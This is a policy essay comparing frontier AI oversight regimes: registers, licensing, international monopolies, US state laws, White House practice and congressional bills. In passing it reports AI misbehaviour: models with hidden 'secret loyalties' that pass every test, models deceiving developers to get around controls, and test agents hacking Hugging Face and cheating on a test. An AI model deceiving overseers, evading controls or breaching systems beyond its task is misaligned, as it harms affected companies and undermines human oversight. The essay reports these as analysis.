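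Deterrence also depends on rival states seeing the project in time. Barnett and Scher (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic by default, write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that laboratories would need security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for foreign states to see in and interfere. States would also have to act before the leader gained a decisive lead. That is difficult if the leader is advancing through better software on chips it already has, since satellite images would show no new buildings. A confidential national register wouldn't help foreign governments either, though one that rival states shared might.

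### The light-touch scenario

Barnett and Scher also examine a future close to the one the optimists want. In their "Light-Touch" scenario, private companies go on developing AI with little government intervention, although the government may require some security measures. Registration alone would be a very light version. They compare it with three alternatives:

- In a US national project, the government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide.
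- Under the threat of sabotage, states hold one another back much as Hendrycks and colleagues describe.
- An "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI work worldwide. It would lead to a halt that might last decades.

Their ratings are below. "Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
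|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

They doubt that light-touch oversight can last, because governments are unlikely to stay out of a technology that affects the balance of military power. They see three ways the development of advanced AI might end well. One actor could gain a decisive lead and impose control on everyone else, defensive technology could make other people's AI harmless, or the United States and China could agree to monitor each other. All three require that aligning AI, meaning getting it to pursue the goals people intend, turns out to be fairly easy. They are pessimistic about the defensive route because defenses would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and threats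 of retaliation don't deter suicidal terrorists.

The table summarizes its authors' judgment, and its case against light touch is strongest for readers who already share their view that losing control is the default outcome. They refer readers elsewhere for the argument. The comparison is also uneven, because they list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt, but the low ratings are for a halt that works.

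Suppose, with invented numbers, that light-touch oversight carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a halt that works carries 2 percent, and an attempted halt that collapses into a secret race carries 15 percent. If q is the chance that the halt works, attempting it is safer only when 2q + 15(1 − q) is less than 10, so q must be above about 38 percent. People who agree entirely about the dangers of AI could still disagree about whether a halt is that likely to work.

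Barnett and Scher's more modest request is to build the off switch without yet deciding to use it. This avoids most of the losses from slower progress, and it resembles Buterin's plan for an emergency cut in computing power. The switch would still give great power to whoever controlled it. They acknowledge that someone could abuse it for authoritarian ends, but think careful design and shared control among states can reduce the risk.

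### Why a monopoly might need fewer inspectors

A strict rule in one country raises the question of what other countries will do. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think national standards can restrain companies but work poorly when countries gain by cutting corners, especially in secretive military programs. They compare three international arrangements, which differ mainly in what must be checked.

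| Arrangement | What somebody has to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation: a few powers keep the technology and stop it from spreading | Goods and know-how crossing borders | The powers in the club can go on taking risks |
| Verified restrictions: every state accepts limits on development | What each large data center is doing | Major powers have no record of accepting such limits |
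| International monopoly: one body does all the most advanced work | Whether anyone else has the means to do it | Whoever captures the body gains enormous power |

Nonproliferation is the easiest kind of control to agree on, because it preserves the strongest states' advantage and because one more cheater changes little. The tenth country to get nuclear weapons affects the balance of power far less than the first did. Nonproliferation is enough if the danger from AI levels off, so that countries with safe systems have little to gain from building riskier ones. But if each improvement brings a new risk, the countries that already have advanced AI will keep taking those risks.

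Verified restrictions would cover that danger, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers limited a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The treaty banning biological weapons is not a clear exception, because the major powers that signed it had nuclear weapons, which were better deterrents, and it included no means of verification. The Soviet Union also violated it. The United States left the treaty that limited missile defenses once such defenses began to look workable. Limits could also hold many rivals just short of a breakthrough, where each has the most to gain by cheating. The optimists' world of evenly matched developers has the same problem.

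A monopoly held by an international body is the most drastic arrangement, but it might need the least intrusive monitoring. Under verified restrictions, states and companies keep their data centers, so an inspector has to learn what is running on them to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Governments guard that kind of information. Under a monopoly, nobody else is allowed to have enough advanced chips to train an advanced model, so an inspector only has to find out where the chips are, not what they are computing. If the international body were far enough ahead, some rivals might not bother to cheat.

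The idea goes back to 1946, when the Acheson–Lilienthal report, prepared for the US government, proposed an international authority over all uranium and thorium, including the mines. The plan, which failed, was based on its writers' unanimous conclusion that inspection alone could not provide security.

Keeping track of chips would still be a large job. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) say that trusting chips with built-in devices that check or restrict their use would take a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers, observers from each major bloc inside the factories, and intelligence agencies looking for violations. They also suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices past the other checks, the chance that the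 sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would take a sample of about three in a thousand, but a single compromised chip might be enough to steal a model's weights.

A monopoly also does little about models that are already widespread. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that if fairly modest AI can help with biological weapons, the world would need some form of global verification as well as the monopoly. They conclude it is too soon to say which arrangement is most feasible.

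### Who would control the controllers?

Howard worried that a licensing board would hand power to a few companies. That worry is most severe with a single project. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a leader could use advanced AI to replace soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, with systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could have its systems build secret loyalties into the next generation, which might pass every test and later run military robots. Or a few people could keep the best AI for weapons design, hacking and political strategy to themselves. These scenarios depend on abilities well beyond those of current AI.

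Forethought thinks the danger is significantly higher if only one project is at the frontier, and it advises governments to avoid centralization unless they need it to reduce other risks. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that rival projects can expose one another's wrongdoing and have to sell their best systems to keep up, which gives everyone else access. Rules could make a single project do the same, but its leaders could break them once they had enough power, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses business.

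The safety benefits of a single project are also less clear than they look. American companies would stop racing each other, but China might speed up in response. A single project would have fewer entry points to guard and more money for security, but it would also attract more determined thieves. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralization is "probably net bad" but stress how unsure they are. They say they could be wrong if governments can't secure several projects or regulate the race between them, or if the danger from AI itself outweighs the danger from concentrated power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many supporters of central control would.

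Supporters of a single project reply that power is already concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It acknowledges that this would reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, but argues that a clear lead would reduce the incentive to cut corners on safety.

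A race without central control can also end with one winner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that countries or companies at the frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, if AI improves itself fast enough. Barnett and Scher add that having many developers doesn't rule out a power grab, because someone with advanced AI could still use methods such as extortion.

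Let w be the chance that an open race leaves one dominant winner, a the chance that this winner abuses its power, and c the chance that a central project abuses its power. Considering only the risk of abuse, the central project is safer only if c is less than w × a. If w is 30 percent and a is 50 percent, c must be below 15 percent. Legal limits and outside scrutiny lower c, while w depends largely on the speed of AI progress. The optimists' objection to central control therefore depends partly on their belief that nobody will gain a decisive lead, and it is much weaker if that belief is wrong.

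Forethought also describes arrangements between a free race and a monopoly. Under one, several projects compete but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model, which amounts to licensing. Under another, the leader must sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, so that nobody falls too far behind. Licensing preserves competition if several companies can get a license, though a captured board could still use it to shut out newcomers.

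The people who worry most about concentrated power therefore want much more than a register. Forethought asks developers to share information about their models' capabilities and how they use their compute. It also wants auditors to check the models, their training data and their training code for secret loyalties. A developer could register a model with secret loyalties accurately and on time without knowing or admitting whom it would obey.

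## How far beyond registration have governments gone?

The United States had something close to a national register of frontier models for about a year. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on a Cold War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about its training runs, how it protected the weights, who held them and the results of its safety tests. Officials could not stop a model, but they could learn of it before it existed because companies also had to report planned runs. McKernon and colleagues' design would not have given them that early notice.

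In September 2024 the department proposed turning this into quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a shift toward winning the AI race, particularly against China, and away from rules the new administration found burdensome. States kept passing AI laws, and by the summer of 2026 the federal government was also intervening far more forcefully than Biden's order had allowed.

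### Europe and China

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a general-purpose model has taken, or will take, more than 10²⁵ operations. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach that threshold in under twelve days and the American one in 116. The Commission keeps a public list of these models. Their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

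Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall one. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a research model that its developer never meant to sell, like the one behind most of the trouble at OpenAI in July.

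China's filing system works like a license to release for chatbots open to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to public services that might sway opinion. Before launch, the provider submits a security assessment to the internet regulator, which also tests the service. The service cannot lawfully open until the filing is complete. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it. The tests focus mainly on content, including political material the state forbids, so passing them is weak evidence about the risk of hacking or loss of control. The measures also exempt models that a company uses only for its own research.

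### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, finds that these laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it will measure and limit catastrophic risk. California does not require anyone to register, but it requires the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also requires every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model by the time the model is released.

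Starting January 1, 2027, New York will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (*Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The statement must list the company's names, offices, three contacts and major owners, including anyone with a stake of 5 percent or more if the company is privately held. Companies must renew it every two years, or sooner if something important changes, and the state will publish a list of everyone who has filed.

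The section requires no information about the models themselves, although the office that runs the register may request more information. It gives the office no grounds to reject a complete and truthful statement. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

New York's law goes beyond registration. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, large developers must every three months send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This gives officials information about models that are never released to the public.

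Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that Illinois, unlike the other two states, will require developers above the $500 million threshold to hire an independent firm every year from 2028 to check their compliance. These audits can catch a company breaking its own safety framework, but they are less likely to catch a framework that was too weak to begin with.

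The table places these regimes on the ladder, along with the federal practice described below.

| Regime | Place on the ladder | Main filing | Serious incidents due | Can officials block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 to January 2025 | Registration with test results | Training plans, security, test results | No separate deadline | No |
| EU AI Act | Registration, incident reporting, some supervision | Notice within two weeks of 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days | Yes, after release |
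| China | Licensing of release, for public services | Security assessment before launch | Under separate rules | Yes |
| California | Public disclosure and incident reporting | Framework, and a report at each release | 15 days | No |
| New York, from 2027 | The same, plus registration | Ownership and contacts every two years | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, from 2027 | The same as California, plus audits from 2028 | Framework, reports, audits | 72 hours | No |
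| White House practice | Close to licensing of release | Unpublished | Unpublished | In practice, yes |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours for the most urgent cases, which in California and New York means an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The difference between 72 hours and 15 days is large if a rogue system is spreading, since a population that doubles daily grows about 4,000-fold in the extra twelve days. New York's deadline runs from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so a company can't easily extend it by delaying a formal conclusion.

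The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, the states' definition includes unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so their developer could have been required to report only on the basis of deception, and its lawyers could have disputed whether cheating on a test met the definition. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would be broader. Three of the four reporting triggers in its July version require no harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

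### Does release already need approval in Washington?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Officially, approval is not required, and the president's June 2 executive order disclaims mandatory licensing.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the federal government's involvement in AI model releases. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which Sam Altman wrote was at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. In early August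 officials reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such models and declined to publish it.

The libertarian Cato Institute reached a view similar to that of the liberal Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of this president. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argued that the administration's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI". A drug company can at least read the standards it has to meet and challenge a refusal in court.

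The remark therefore holds up as a description of that summer. One leading developer lost its public models because of a government order, and another waited for permission after seeing this. But calling approval a general rule would be too strong. No statute requires it, a company could challenge the export controls in court, and because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether every release since has gone through it.

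Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while clearing a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Howard's fear about licensing boards applies even more to this board because it has no published rules.

### The September accord

The administration's public program is lighter. On September 29, 2026, it announced a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic that contained four commitments but no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines followed in December, after the companies met the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical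 controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it should aim to have a committee of independent directors review its compliance.

If the companies keep to this, outside auditors will be in place a year before Illinois requires them. But the accord is only a promise, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed it, and a careless newcomer is unlikely to sign.

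### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would replace this mixture with law. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them in-house. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which is a weaker version of the liability rule Buterin prefers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan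 AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs defended the plan by pointing out that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies' systems.

The draft would also give CAISI, the government's testing center, powers that no earlier bill proposed. CAISI could require developers to keep the growth of their models' capabilities, or the resources that go into building them, within set limits, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, the process most likely to turn a small lead into a decisive one.

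Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, under which developers would need approval before releasing any advanced model. Private verification organizations would do the testing.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It also relies on private verifiers and would set no binding federal safety standards. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the original version, introduced in July with Republican Jay Obernolte as sponsor. That version would have created a public federal registry of large developers, meaning those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, counted over three years, and required them to undergo a yearly compliance audit. Developers with ten times that spending and over $5 billion in revenue would have had to keep a licensed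 verifier permanently at work, with access to unredacted records at any time.

That verifier would have had a harder job than an Illinois auditor, because it would have had to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The July bill would also have replaced state laws on the same subjects, but the revised bill would not.

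The July version would have reduced the government's power in one respect. Federal officials could have restricted a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through its emergency orders. A president could no longer have used export controls for that purpose, and the developer would have had a hearing and the right to appeal to a court.

### The case for stopping lower

The November elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress, and many of its members want strict rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that says it prefers a light touch. He sees this as an opening for modest legislation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. This is a good forecast of what can pass, but it isn't evidence that such legislation would be enough.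 Despite its stated preference for a light touch, the administration took Anthropic's models offline in June.

Another argument is that legislators focus too narrowly on developers. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it at the developers, who can't be expected to do it alone. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. The approach works well for a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool but badly when agents attack a company from inside a developer's own test.

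In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan doubt both regulating AI models and regulating their uses. They argue that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so, because they fall on everyone who uses AI. They would instead regulate companies, selecting the few that matter by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research. A company's security, its internal use of models and its research methods all affect the danger, and none of these is a property of a single model. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model without anyone having to decide whether that model counted.

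Spending is also harder to disguise than compute, since a developer can split a training run into smaller ones more easily than it can hide a billion dollars. But a spending test could miss a small firm that cheaply copies the leaders' models and publishes the weights. Legislators have moved partway toward this idea. California and New York use revenue to single out the largest developers, and the July FRONTIER Act added spending as a criterion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal deals more with whom to regulate than how strictly, so it is compatible with a register or with much stricter rules.

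In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for stricter rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that leading companies ask for such rules because they can afford to comply and their challengers can't.

The thresholds partly address this, because they would exempt a start-up from nearly everything, but a challenger would cross them at about the time it became a serious rival. Companies can also capture a law by weakening it. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft that Anthropic was showing legislators in October. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was.

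### The case for going higher

A month later, Amodei asked for considerably more in his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

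The wait targets the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It would give evaluators time to examine a model before its work went into its successor, but the developer would lose some of its lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so American companies could wait once, and perhaps twice, and still be ahead. A third wait would erase the lead if the developers could do nothing useful in the meantime and nobody in China waited.

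A coalition of advocacy groups, from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, went further and asked for the government to set binding safety standards. Their September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), also called for mandatory, independent audits and a federal law that lets states be stricter. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

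The accord thirteen days later met none of these demands, since even its audits are voluntary. The SAFE draft meets all of them. The revised FRONTIER Act fails the first, which the coalition considered the minimum. The letter's argument is strongest on audits, because the 2026 incidents showed how much outsiders depend on a company's own account. It is weaker on standards, because a government has to know what to measure before it can set binding standards, and McKernon and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the tests were ready.

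### Starting light and tightening on evidence

That uncertainty is the main reason to begin with light duties and add stricter ones later. *Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, defends a version of this approach. It argues that governments should invest now in the ability to act on advanced AI, while holding back from restrictions they might regret. This costs more than a register, because officials need expertise, information and legal powers before they know whether they will use them.

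It is difficult to choose what should trigger tighter oversight, though a serious incident is the obvious candidate. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then have suspended a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days on a full one. Renewing a suspension would have required a new finding, and the Secretary would have carried the burden of proof. These time limits partly address Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that emergency powers become permanent.

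But the bill defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that. A system that gained power slowly through lawful business might never appear to pose an imminent danger.

Measurements can give an earlier warning than incidents. A legislature could impose stricter duties when a model reaches a certain score on a test of hacking or biology skills, or when AI research inside a company reaches a certain pace. Anthropic's safety policy uses the second kind of trigger, with a threshold of AI doubling the pace of research. Officials would need regular access to these measurements, and New York's quarterly summaries are the closest existing source.

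Thresholds based on size also need adjusting. The July bill would have let the regulator raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but its summary mentions no power to lower them. Because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a threshold that can only rise would leave out increasingly dangerous models.

Tighter oversight also takes time to start after a government decides on it. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would begin 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in the middle of 2028. By METR's estimates, the length of the coding tasks that models can complete would grow about sixfold in that time at the older doubling rate, and about 35-fold at the recent one. Until then, the Secretary could issue emergency orders. That power would be available almost immediately, possibly before the evaluators who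 should inform the orders had started work.
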